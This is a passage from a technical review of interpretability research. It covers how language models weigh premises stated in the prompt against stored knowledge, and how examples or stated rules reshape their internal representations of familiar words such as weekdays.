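Many prompts blur the distinction, as Stringli and colleagues' questions about redefined constants did. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) give a clearer example in *Competition of Mechanisms*, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The word "Redefine" suggests that a definition will follow, but the next sentence is a false statement that gives "iPhone" no new meaning. A model could treat that statement as a supposition, a mistake, or just text to repeat.

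### Tracing the stored and the stated answer

Ortu and colleagues studied how the answer a model has stored ("Apple") competes with the one stated in the prompt ("Google"). They used 10,000 prompts and two older models, GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 ranked the prompt's answer above the stored one 96% of the time.

They first applied the logit lens at every layer and position to measure how strongly the residual stream favoured each answer. In GPT-2's early layers, the stored answer was strongest at the position of the subject, "iPhone", and the stated answer was strongest at "Google". Later layers moved both to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. The stated answer began to lead after the fifth of the 12 layers, and its lead then grew.

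The researchers then looked for the parts of the model that produced that lead. Each layer adds the output of its attention heads to the residual stream, then the output of an MLP, which processes each position separately. The researchers measured how much each part raised the score of "Google" relative to "Apple" at the last position. Attention had more effect than the MLPs, and a few heads accounted for much of it. Several heads in layers 7 to 10 promoted "Google". Two other heads, in layers 10 and 11, supplied almost 70% of the total push in the opposite direction.

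The stored answer, "Apple", gained mostly because those two heads attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its score. One might have expected them to retrieve "Apple" from the position of "iPhone" instead.

To test this, the researchers multiplied these two heads' attention from the last position to "Google" by five. GPT-2 then gave the stored answer 50% of the time instead of 4%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia raised its rate from 30% to 50%. Switching off the two heads in GPT-2 cut its rate of stored answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

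### Supposing a fact or copying a word

GPT-2 might have output "Google" because it was answering from the premise, or because it was completing a sentence that had just appeared in the prompt. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, tested this by changing the prompts. Replacing "Redefine" with words such as "Verify", "Review" or "Fact Check" made little difference, and GPT-2 gave the stored answer 1.9% to 6.4% of the time. But when the prompt ended with a question, "What company developed iPhone?", the rate rose from 5.0% to 49.8%.

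Because the premise was the same in both versions, much of GPT-2's apparent acceptance of it depended on the repeated wording. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers filtered the two sets of prompts separately. Still, if GPT-2 had been using the premise that Google developed the iPhone, it should have given that answer to a direct question too.

Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced most of the original findings but found some limits. Without the false statement, GPT-2 gave the true answer as its top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts, so it may have had no firmly stored answer to override in many of the others. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or electronics, whose names often include the maker, as in "Honda Aviator". This probably explains why the stored answer seemed to be located at the subject. In most other categories, GPT-2 still usually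 gave the stated answer after the researchers boosted the two heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the most influential heads raised the share of stored answers only from 15% to 22%.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) had already used a question format in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They told models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for Poland's capital. Across 62,992 pairings of countries with wrong capitals, Pythia-1.4B gave the stated city 26% of the time and the capital it had learned in training 43% of the time. It was more likely to give the learned capital for countries that appeared often in its training text.

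One attention head favoured the capitals the model had learned in training, and another favoured those given in the prompt. Multiplying the first head's output by −0.7, which reversed and weakened its contribution, raised the share of answers that matched the prompt to 86.2% and cut the share that matched training to 4%. Strengthening the second head had a smaller effect.

The first head promoted geographical words in general, and the same intervention did not work on facts from other fields. Yu and colleagues therefore concluded that the head handles a particular kind of knowledge, not truth in general.

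Both teams could change which of two words the model produced, but that doesn't show that they changed the premise it was answering from. A further test would be to ask Pythia, after the intervention, where Poland's parliament is. If it still answers "Warsaw", the intervention may have changed only the answer about the capital.

### Familiar tasks under altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested whole tasks instead of single facts. They took 11 tasks that models could often do, including addition, chess and logic, and changed a rule in each. If a model had learned a general method, it should do about as well under the new rule. They tested four models, now several generations old, of which GPT-4 was the strongest.

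In one task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where there is no digit 9 and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. To add 45 + 36 in base 10, we add 5 + 6 to get eleven, write 1 and carry 1, then add 4 + 3 + 1 to get 8, so the answer is 81. In base 9, eleven is one nine and two units, so we write 2 and carry 1. The next column again gives 8, so the answer is 82.

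The base-9 addition task redefines the numerals, although the study calls it counterfactual. In base 9, "45" means forty-one, "36" means thirty-three and "82" means seventy-four. Forty-one plus thirty-three is seventy-four in any base, so no fact of arithmetic has changed. The logic task is closer to a supposition, because its altered premises contradict common sense but use words with their ordinary meanings.

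A model that answers 81 may have ignored the instruction to use base 9. To check for this, the researchers also asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 18 is followed by 20. Half of the questions required a carry like this and half didn't, so a model that counted in base 10 would get about half of them right. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| Task | Base 10 | Base 9 |
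|---|---|---|
| Addition, answering directly | 100% | 23.4% |
| Addition, reasoning step by step | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Addition, reasoning after 16 solved examples | 99.9% | 88.4% |
| Giving the next number | 100% | 90.0% |

GPT-4 evidently recognized the new base but often failed to add in it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 may be slightly harder in itself, since its sums have more digits on average, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. A two-digit sum involves only two decisions about carrying, so a model that got each one right 90% of the time would still get about 81% of the sums right.

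GPT-4 also scored 82.3% in base 8 when answering directly. Base 8 is further from base 10 than base 9 is, but it is more common in computing, so practice probably mattered more than how far the base was from 10. The improvement with solved examples suggests that GPT-4 could use base 9, but not reliably from an instruction alone.

A later benchmark, *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), reuses tasks that change the number base or make a programming language count list positions from 1 instead of 0. It labels the parts of a problem, such as the number base, which the premise changes, and the list of numbers, which stays the same. These labels could help researchers find where a model goes wrong.

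### Carrying a premise through to its consequences

To follow a supposition, a model has to replace one fact and keep others. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

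The correct answer, "Italy", is also in the premise, so a model could get it right by copying. The researchers therefore also used two other kinds of question. The table shows an example of each.

| Question | Ignoring the premise | Copying the place named in it | Supposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | France | Italy | Italy |
| If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | French | Spain | Spanish |
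| If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | France | Canada | France |

Each of the three strategies gives a different answer to the second question, though the intended answer is disputable because a city could change countries and keep its language. The third question tests whether the model uses a premise only when it is relevant.

To study how models learn to answer such questions, the researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial facts, then on equal numbers of all three kinds of question. The models first learned to repeat the name in the premise, which gave the right answer to questions like the Eiffel Tower one. They never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises. But when the initial training included counterfactual questions, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest kind of question. A model of this design can therefore learn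 when to apply a supposition.

Yamin and colleagues also gave yes-or-no questions about causes to GPT-4o and to GPT-5 in its thinking mode. Both did well when the premise agreed with what they had learned or was irrelevant. When the premise contradicted what they had learned, both scored close to 50%, no better than guessing. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth.

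Unclear questions may partly explain that result. A model could apply the premise that rain expands deserts, and so makes more room for cacti, but still answer "no" because too much rain kills them. The premise adds an effect of rain without removing the others. The researchers also used a language model to generate the chains of causes, which may have produced other unclear cases.

Correct answers are harder to dispute when the questions are about tables. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) changed facts in tables of football data, such as players' nationalities and countries' capitals, and asked models questions about them. They instructed the models to use only the tables, but didn't tell them that any facts were false. Each question had a version with the original data that required the same steps. The table shows the percentage of questions that two small commercial models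 answered correctly.

| Type of question | GPT-5.4-Mini, true facts | GPT-5.4-Mini, changed facts | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, true facts | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one table | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 |
| Combining tables | 94.9 | 84.8 | 94.9 | 88.6 |
| Several steps, such as ordering by date | 77.0 | 58.1 | 94.6 | 89.2 |

Both models made no errors when they only had to read a false fact. On the 74 hardest questions, GPT-5.4-Mini made 14 more errors with false facts than with true ones, while Gemini made four more. Both versions required the same steps, so the length of the reasoning alone can't explain the extra errors.

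The gap could still include ordinary reasoning errors. Wang and Liu found that many explanations for changed answers appealed to real-world knowledge, but they had not yet counted how many wrong answers matched the original data. If a changed table gives Spain's capital as Oslo, answering "Madrid" suggests stored knowledge interfered, while answering "Lima" suggests the model read the wrong row. The models also had no instructions to reason step by step, which might have helped.

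Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one on problems with rules that contradicted ordinary facts.

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) found related failures when it gave models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, correct facts that conflicted with what they had learned. The facts often helped little and sometimes made performance worse. The study attributes this to both poor use of the new facts and flawed reasoning. It asked the models to update their knowledge rather than suppose something false, but both tasks require working out what else follows from the change.

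None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how often those models fail in this way.

### What a failure shows about a model's concepts

A model can place the Eiffel Tower in Italy, as a premise requires, without changing its criteria for "country" or "tower". If it still places the tower in France, it may have flexible concepts but have failed to apply the premise, so such failures don't show that a model's concepts are fixed.

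A model can also accept a premise and then reason badly with it. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on logical arguments and other reasoning problems, some of which contradicted what the models had learned. A valid argument might conclude that all cats are Siamese. The prompts told the models to reason only from the premises, but the models averaged 72% accuracy when the content was believable and 58% when it wasn't.

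The researchers then asked the models to judge whether a statement was factually true before working on the logic. This halved the gap, from 14 points to 7. The premises had not changed, so at least some of the earlier failures were not due to an inability to reason from them. The question may have helped the models detect the conflict, or it may have made clear that truth and logical validity were separate.

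Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap in Joishy and colleagues' logical arguments, but GPT-5.4-Mini's gap grew on harder questions about tables. The extra steps in the logical arguments were all written in the prompt, but the model had to find each intermediate fact in the tables, such as a player's country. This may have given it more chances to use a remembered fact instead of the one in the table.

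To find out why a model fails, one has to compare several questions about the same premise. Suppose that Pluto has the same mass as Earth. By Margot's test, it would then be a planet. An experimenter could ask the following:

- **Is Pluto heavier than Mars?** The answer should change to "yes". A model that gets this wrong has probably not taken in the premise.
- **Is Mercury heavier than Mars?** The answer should still be "no". A model that now answers "yes" may be applying the premise too widely.
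- **Is Pluto a planet?** The answer should be "yes", if the prompt includes Margot's test. This requires the model to work out a consequence that the premise doesn't state.
- **Is Zorn a planet?** Zorn is an invented body with Earth's mass and Pluto's orbit, and the answer should again be "yes". The reasoning is the same as for Pluto, but the model has no stored answer.

The comparison between Pluto and Zorn is the most informative. If a model answers the first two questions correctly but gets both Pluto and Zorn wrong, it probably has trouble with the reasoning. If it gets only Pluto wrong, what it has learned about Pluto is probably interfering.

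## Whether representations reorganise around meanings shown by example

Comparing a model's answers, as with Pluto and Zorn, can show what information the model relies on, but not how it arranges that information internally. To study this, researchers measure the distances between the model's vectors for different words. The pattern of these distances is called *representational geometry*. If a prompt uses familiar words in a new way without defining them, the distances may change to fit the new use.

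### Unrelated words on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", at random on a four-by-four grid. Starting from one word, they repeatedly moved to a random neighbour (a word directly above, below or beside the current one) and listed every word they reached. The prompt contained only this list, which might begin "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", and didn't mention the grid. Llama-3.1-8B had to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the current word was a valid answer.

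To show how the model represents the 16 words, the researchers took the residual stream at one layer and averaged each word's vectors over its appearances in the last 50 words. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. They plotted the 16 averages along the first two directions to make a two-dimensional map.

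As the prompt grew longer, the map came to look like the grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. It likewise came to look like a ring when the words formed a ring and the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were far apart. Their vectors were still fairly close at layer 6, as expected of two fruits, but were on nearly opposite sides of the map by layer 26 of 32.

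### Measuring how well the vectors fit the grid

A flat map uses only two of the 4,096 dimensions in each vector, so the researchers also used a measure that covers all of them. *Dirichlet energy* adds up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

*E* = Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> ‖*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − *h*<sub>*j*</sub>‖²

Here *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the average vector for word *i*, and *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum includes each pair in both orders, so it counts every link twice.

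Suppose three words form a path, a–b–c, and each vector is a single number. The energy is lower when the numbers follow the order of the path.

| Positions of a, b and c | Squared distance a–b | Squared distance b–c | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

Energy can be low even when the vectors don't fit the path. For example, if all three words were at position 0, the energy would be zero, but the vectors would contain no information about the path. To rule out this solution, Park and colleagues repeated their measurements after rescaling the vectors, and got similar but noisier results.

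They compared the energy with the model's accuracy, which they defined as the total probability it gave to valid neighbours. Energy reached its lowest point shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to make valid predictions.

A simpler possibility is that the model looks up which words followed the current one earlier in the prompt. To test this, the researchers calculated the probability that a model with perfect recall would already have seen the current word. For a prompt of *l* words drawn at random from a set of *n*, this is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)<sup>*l*</sup>. With a set of 50 words, it is 64% for a prompt of 50 words and 98% for a prompt of 200. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then steeply. But this only rules out a model that recalls a pair perfectly after seeing it once or twice. A model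 that copies pairs less reliably could improve more slowly.

The researchers also tested whether moving a word on the map changes the model's predictions. They changed the current word's first two components to match the average for another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time on the ring and 57% on the grid, compared with 20% and 17% without the change. Changing three components raised the rates to 77% and 68%. The map, or something correlated with it, therefore affects the model's predictions, although Park and colleagues describe the causal link as incomplete.

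### Weekdays keep their ordinary order

The words on the grid had no obvious relation to one another, so few existing associations conflicted with the new arrangement. The days of the week are a harder case because models already represent them in a circle. Park and colleagues rearranged the seven days on a ring so that no day was next to its usual neighbours, and gave Llama pairs of adjacent days from the new ring.

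The ordinary circle remained in the first two principal components, where lines drawn between the new neighbours crossed the circle and formed a star. In the third and fourth components, the same lines formed a ring. The model had added the new order without removing the old one, which still accounted for more of the variation between the vectors.

The model's predictions changed more completely than its representations. At first they followed the ordinary order of the week, but this tendency weakened quickly as the prompt contradicted it, and with enough examples the model predicted neighbours in the new ring. So the arrangement that accounts for most of the variation in the representations may not be the one that determines the answer. Similarly, when labels are flipped, a model can still represent the ordinary meaning internally while its answers go against it.

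### Copying pairs instead of learning a grid

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model can do this task without learning the grid. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. *Previous-token heads* add information about each word to the position of the word after it. After "apple bird", for example, the position of "bird" contains information about "apple". When "apple" appears again, an *induction head* finds that information and makes the model more likely to predict "bird" next. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours on the grid, so copying an earlier pair always gives a valid step.

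Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they showed each of these behaviours, then switched off the highest-ranked heads. The table shows approximate accuracy on the four-by-four grid.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 60% |
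| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% |

Removing the top 32 previous-token heads broke up the map, but removing the top 32 induction heads left it in place, even though accuracy fell by more than half. A model can therefore have a good map and still predict badly.

Arditi's explanation for the map is that previous-token heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many appearances, a word's vector then contains a little of all its neighbours. To see whether this would be enough, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector **e**<sub>*i*</sub> and added the average of its neighbours' vectors once:

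**ẽ**<sub>*i*</sub> = **e**<sub>*i*</sub> + average of **e**<sub>*j*</sub> over the neighbours *j* of *i*

The random vectors showed no pattern, but after this single step the first two principal components showed a clear grid.

The path a–b–c shows why this works. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so if each has length 1, every pair starts with a squared distance of 2. After mixing, a becomes a + b, b becomes b + (a + c)/2, and c becomes c + b. The squared distances from a to b and from b to c are now both 0.5, while the squared distance from a to c is still 2. The energy has fallen from 8 to 2 without any step that infers that the words form a path.

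The real model also shows signs of mixing. When "math" followed "plane" or "egg", its vector tended to lie between the average vector for "math" and the average vector for the preceding word.

Arditi acknowledges that the toy model is much simpler than a language model. A real attention head transforms the previous word's vector before adding it and can pass on only part of the information. Arditi also tested only one task, in which copying pairs is enough to succeed. The main gap in the explanation is that it doesn't show why the grid appears clearly only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Averaging over more appearances can't explain the delay in Park and colleagues' plots, because they always used a window of the last 50 words.

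*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a theory that may fill this gap. In this theory, attention averages over all the earlier appearances of a word's neighbours, not just the word immediately before it. These averages become more stable as the prompt grows, and each layer averages again. Repeated averaging removes differences between neighbouring words faster than differences between distant parts of the grid. Most of a word's ordinary meaning is unrelated to its place on the grid, so it fades along with the differences between neighbours.

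Yang and colleagues assume the pattern of attention instead of deriving it. In their theory, each position attends to some mixture of the same word, its neighbours, all words and the first token, which they report covers over 70% of the attention connections in a real model. The theory also predicted that the model would tolerate mistakes in the walk. When they made 1% of the steps jump to a random word, Llama eventually stopped predicting invalid steps. Like Arditi's toy model, the theory explains how a map could form in a model even if its predictions don't depend on it.

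### Evidence that copying is not the whole explanation

Even if mixing creates the map, later layers might still use it. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) tested this by removing the three dimensions of Llama's residual stream that best captured the map. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas removing three random dimensions left it almost unchanged at 89.7%.

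Removing the map's dimensions and switching off the top two previous-token heads together reduced accuracy more than either change did alone. With the top 32 heads switched off, accuracy was 28%, and removing the map's dimensions too lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the map is part of how these heads help the model, not just a by-product. But if mixing creates the map, the same dimensions also contain information about which word came before, which induction heads need. Removing them could therefore disrupt copying even if the model never uses the map itself.

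In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a task that a model can't solve by copying exact pairs. Each of the 16 places on their grid had four words of a similar kind, such as four animals or four foods. At each step of the walk, the prompt showed one of the four at random. The researchers left some pairings of words from neighbouring places out of the prompt, then tested the model on them.

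Gemma-2-27B still scored these words higher than words from places that weren't neighbours, though the effect was weaker than for pairs it had seen. It must have generalised, but perhaps only from similar words. If "dog" had led to "bread", the model might expect "cat" to lead to "bread" too. The false induction heads that Halawi and colleagues found behaved similarly, matching one vegetable with another. Hosseini and colleagues did not intervene on the model, so they can't tell whether it used a representation of the grid or this looser kind of copying.

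Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, built prompts in which each stretch of 100 tokens came from a walk on either a grid or a ring. In one version, the grid and ring used the same 16 words, so every word had one set of neighbours on the grid and another on the ring. When grid and ring stretches were equally common, they found both shapes in Llama's average vectors, in directions at right angles to each other. They argue that copying would have blended the two sets of neighbours into one pattern.

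Finding the two shapes in different principal components doesn't show that the model keeps them apart, because principal components are always at right angles to each other. Arditi's mixing step might produce a similar picture if it used both sets of neighbours, which would be easy to check. The energy figures don't support the argument either. The ring's normalised energy rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, although a closer fit should have lowered it.

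Kowalyshyn and colleagues also fitted a model of gradually accumulating evidence to Llama's accuracy. According to the fit, Llama started with a stronger bias against the grid, which has 24 links, than against the ring, which has 16. They say that simple copying would not produce such a bias. But in the version with shared words, one fitted value reached the edge of its permitted range, so the estimated size of the bias may be off.

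Their interventions are more informative. They made 200 pairs of prompts, each with one walk on the grid and one on the ring, both ending in the same word. They then patched activations at the last position and measured the effect on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch to the other graph's neighbours). The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

Patching at layers 26 and 30 even favoured neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the receiving prompt. The researchers take this as evidence that the model was not just repeating pairs from the prompt. But the vector came from another prompt, where those pairs had very probably appeared. A copying circuit could have put the answer into the vector before the researchers moved it, especially by layer 30, where the model has nearly finished its prediction.

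A second intervention avoids much of this problem. The researchers averaged the difference between grid and ring vectors over 1,000 prompts of each kind, then added this average to new ring prompts. At five times its normal strength, it moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid. Subtracting it moved the preference the other way, while a random vector of the same length did almost nothing. Because the researchers added the same vector to every prompt, it can't have been the answer to a particular prompt. It probably carried general information about which graph to follow. It was much less effective for links that the prompt hadn't shown, which suggests that copying still supplies many of the details. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies from the prompt and uses general information about the graph.

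### Encoding a structure and using it

In all of these experiments, the model has to continue the walk, which it can do by copying. A task where copying won't work is a better test of whether the model can use the grid. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) set such a task for four open-weight models from the OLMo 2 family and Google's Gemma 3 family in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation "deployable" in a given context if it helps cause the model's response, and "inert" if it doesn't, even when a researcher can read it from the model's vectors.

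They first varied where the walk appeared in the original task. In one version, the walk was the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The models did well on the first version and poorly on the second, although their vectors fitted the grid about equally well in both. The copying account predicts this, because in the second version the current token is a formatting marker, so an induction head has no word from the walk to match.

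In the main task, the prompt followed the walk with pairs of words related by a rule on the grid. For example, the second word was always two rows below the first. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. That word and the correct answer never appear next to each other in the walk, so there is no pair to copy.

On the four-by-four grid, the models scored about 40%, whether the rule was to move one row down or two. That is not far above what guessing could achieve. For the one-row rule, picking a neighbour at random would score 33%. For the two-row rule, only eight pairs exist and the prompt showed six of them, so a model that guessed among the words not yet used in a pair would have three options and would also score 33%.

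Some models scored over 75% on the same grid when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't their main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues also found that the vectors fitted the grid less well in the example pairs than in the walk. The models may therefore have failed partly because the grid was represented more weakly in the pairs, and not only because they didn't use it. Mixing with the previous word would explain the weaker fit, because the previous word in an example pair is not a neighbour on the grid.

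The researchers also tested four reasoning models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which now have more capable successors. Some had moderate success when the words formed a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when they were given the coordinates, so again applying the rule wasn't the problem. They could usually tell that a walk came from a grid of the right size, but this is easier than working out where each word belongs. A reasoning model can also write down its working and refer back to it, so its successes don't show that it was using a map in its vectors.

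More recent work shows that models can use a map in some prompts. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put worked demonstrations before the two-step task. Each had its own walk, with the words in different places, followed by pairs that showed the rule. Up to 32 demonstrations improved accuracy in nine models from seven families, and they helped even when their walks came from a differently shaped graph. Lepori and colleagues had little success earlier with three demonstrations that all used the same arrangement of words.

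In the Qwen3 models that Matsutani and colleagues examined, demonstrations moved the map of which words were neighbours to directions nearly at right angles to the original ones. A probe trained on the new directions couldn't recover the original map. The demonstrations didn't improve the map, since a probe could identify neighbouring words about equally well with and without them.

The researchers then compared the damage from removing the map with the damage from removing the same number of random dimensions. The extra damage from removing the map was greater when the prompt contained demonstrations. Some of the improvement might come from learning to eliminate words already used, but that wouldn't explain why the map mattered more with demonstrations. So two prompts can produce equally accurate maps that contribute very different amounts to the answer.

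A model may also be more likely to use a structure when its predictions depend on it from the start. On the grid, the last word alone determines which words can come next. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses sequences of two or three letters produced by a process with hidden states. To predict most of these sequences well, a model must use more than the last letter to track how likely each hidden state is.

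Probes could read these probabilities from the vectors of six open models. When the researchers changed the vectors to represent different probabilities, the models' predictions moved towards what those probabilities implied. The changes also directly altered information about the next letter, which may account for some of the effect. The letters had no ordinary meaning that mattered to the task, so the models didn't have to override one.

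### From a changed map to a changed meaning

Park and colleagues relate their results to a theory that a word's meaning depends on its role, including its connections to other words. The walk gives "apple" a new role, since only certain words may now follow it, but it doesn't determine what counts as an apple. A model could use the grid perfectly and still apply "apple" to the same fruit by the same criteria.

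The paper's example of a new meaning is a product called "strawberry". A model that understood the product's announcement should infer that customers can't eat it and might need to charge it. The grid task doesn't test such inferences. If a walk put "strawberry" between "car" and "phone", the model would only have to learn which words could come next.

A map can also form when there is no meaning to change. Arditi's toy model produced one from random vectors, and the letters in Balcells and colleagues' experiment were arbitrary. A map of the grid is therefore not enough to show that the model represents the words with new meanings.

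The model may still have the ordinary meaning in dimensions that the map leaves out, so it would be just as hasty to conclude that this meaning has gone. One could check by asking the model a question after the walk, for example which of the listed words are fruits. A correct answer would show that the model still had its knowledge of apples, even though the map had changed.

The experiments show that examples alone can change the distances between a model's vectors for familiar words. Whether a plot reveals the change can depend on which components it includes. In the weekday experiment, the first two components kept the ordinary order of the week, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth.

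## Whether a stated rule changes the geometry of concepts

When Park and colleagues used examples to teach Llama-3.1-8B a new order for the days of the week, the ordinary order still accounted for most of the variation between the days' vectors. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, stated a new order as a rule instead. In the largest models they tested, the vectors followed the new order and kept almost no trace of the old one. However, David and Fomin read the vectors at the end of the prompt rather than at the word for the day, and this difference matters a great deal.

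Weekdays suit this kind of test better than the words on the grid did. Tuesday is by definition the day after Monday, so reordering the days changes a central part of what "Tuesday" means.

### Comparing vectors with a predicted ring

Each prompt contained a numbered list of the seven days in a random order, with a statement that the normal order did not apply and that the last day led back to the first. A question followed, such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?" The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, three-quarters of the way through the model's layers.

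They then used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience that checks whether the distances between internal states match those a theory predicts. For each day, they averaged the vectors from 36 questions (six wordings, each with one to six steps) into a *centroid*. They then subtracted the mean of all seven centroids from each one, because the vectors share a large common component that makes every pair look alike. Before the subtraction, the average cosine (1 means two vectors point in the same direction) was 0.986 for neighbours in the new order and 0.979 for neighbours in the ordinary one.

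The dissimilarity between two days is one minus the cosine of the angle between their centred centroids:

*D*<sub>*ij*</sub> = 1 − cos(*c*<sub>*i*</sub> − *c̄*, *c*<sub>*j*</sub> − *c̄*)

If the days form a ring, the predicted distance between them is the number of steps by the shorter way round:

*T*<sub>*ij*</sub> = min(|*i* − *j*|, *N* − |*i* − *j*|)

Here *i* and *j* are the days' positions in the order, counting from 0, and *N* is the number of days.

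Suppose the new order is Wednesday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. In the ordinary week, Monday and Tuesday are at positions 0 and 1, so the predicted distance between them is min(1, 6) = 1. In the new order they are at positions 1 and 4, so the distance is min(3, 4) = 3, the greatest possible on a ring of seven. The distance between Monday and Friday falls from 3 to 1. If the rule has rearranged the vectors, Monday's vector should now be closer to Friday's than to Tuesday's.

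The RSA score is the rank correlation between the 21 measured dissimilarities and the 21 predicted distances, so it depends only on which pairs are closer than others, not on how much closer they are. The highest possible score for seven days is about 0.94 rather than 1, because the predicted distances take only three values while the measured dissimilarities almost never tie. If the vectors had kept no trace of the ordinary order, the score against that order would be expected to be near 0 on average.

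### Results in large and small models

David and Fomin tested eight models from Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families. The table shows scores for seven of these models, averaged over ten random orders.

| Model | Days, new order | Days, ordinary order | Months, new order | Months, ordinary order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | −0.06 | +0.59 | +0.23 |
| Gemma-E4B | +0.72 | +0.06 | +0.58 | +0.31 |
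| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | −0.03 | +0.54 | +0.14 |
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | −0.03 | +0.81 | +0.05 |
| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.24 | +0.46 | +0.38 |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.44 | +0.60 | +0.19 |
| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | −0.01 | +0.71 | +0.12 |

Gemma-31B's score of +0.87 for the days is close to the maximum. To check that its vectors had moved, the researchers compared one of the new orders with a prompt that kept the ordinary week. With the ordinary prompt, the vectors scored +0.87 against the ordinary order and −0.10 against the new one, so the same seven words were arranged differently in the two prompts.

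The eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 0.08 against the new order. Qwen-9B largely adopted the new order of the months but kept the ordinary order of the days.

Model size probably strengthens the effect, but model family seems to matter at least as much. David and Fomin conclude that the effect grows with size within each family. This is true of Gemma on the days, but Qwen-9B did worse on the days than Qwen-4B, and the three smaller Gemma models scored about the same on the months. The ordinary order of the days also disappeared as completely in the smallest Gemma as in the largest.

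The tests that compared a new order with an ordinary one used at most twelve items, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the results in the two largest models. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the real centroids 2,000 times, the shuffled labels rarely matched the true labels' score, even with only seven days. The score could still miss a weak remnant of the ordinary week, because it is based on only three possible distances and so describes the shape coarsely.

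The effect occurs with grids as well as rings. When a prompt gave nine keys from a standard keyboard new positions on a three-by-three grid, Qwen-27B scored +0.78 against the new layout and +0.09 against the real one. Gemma-31B scored +0.42 and +0.02.

### A ring or a tree

A model might follow a new order by moving the days around a ring it learned in training. To see whether a rule could also change the ring's shape, David and Fomin arranged the seven days as a family tree, with one day at the top, two children below it and four grandchildren below them. They measured whether days on the same level had similar vectors.

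When the rule described a tree, Gemma-31B scored +0.67 and Qwen-27B +0.68 against the predicted levels. When it described a cycle, they scored +0.72 and +0.71 against the predicted ring. The centroids spanned about four dimensions with the ring and about two with the tree. So the same words can take on quite different arrangements at the same position in the prompt, which reordering a fixed ring could not produce.

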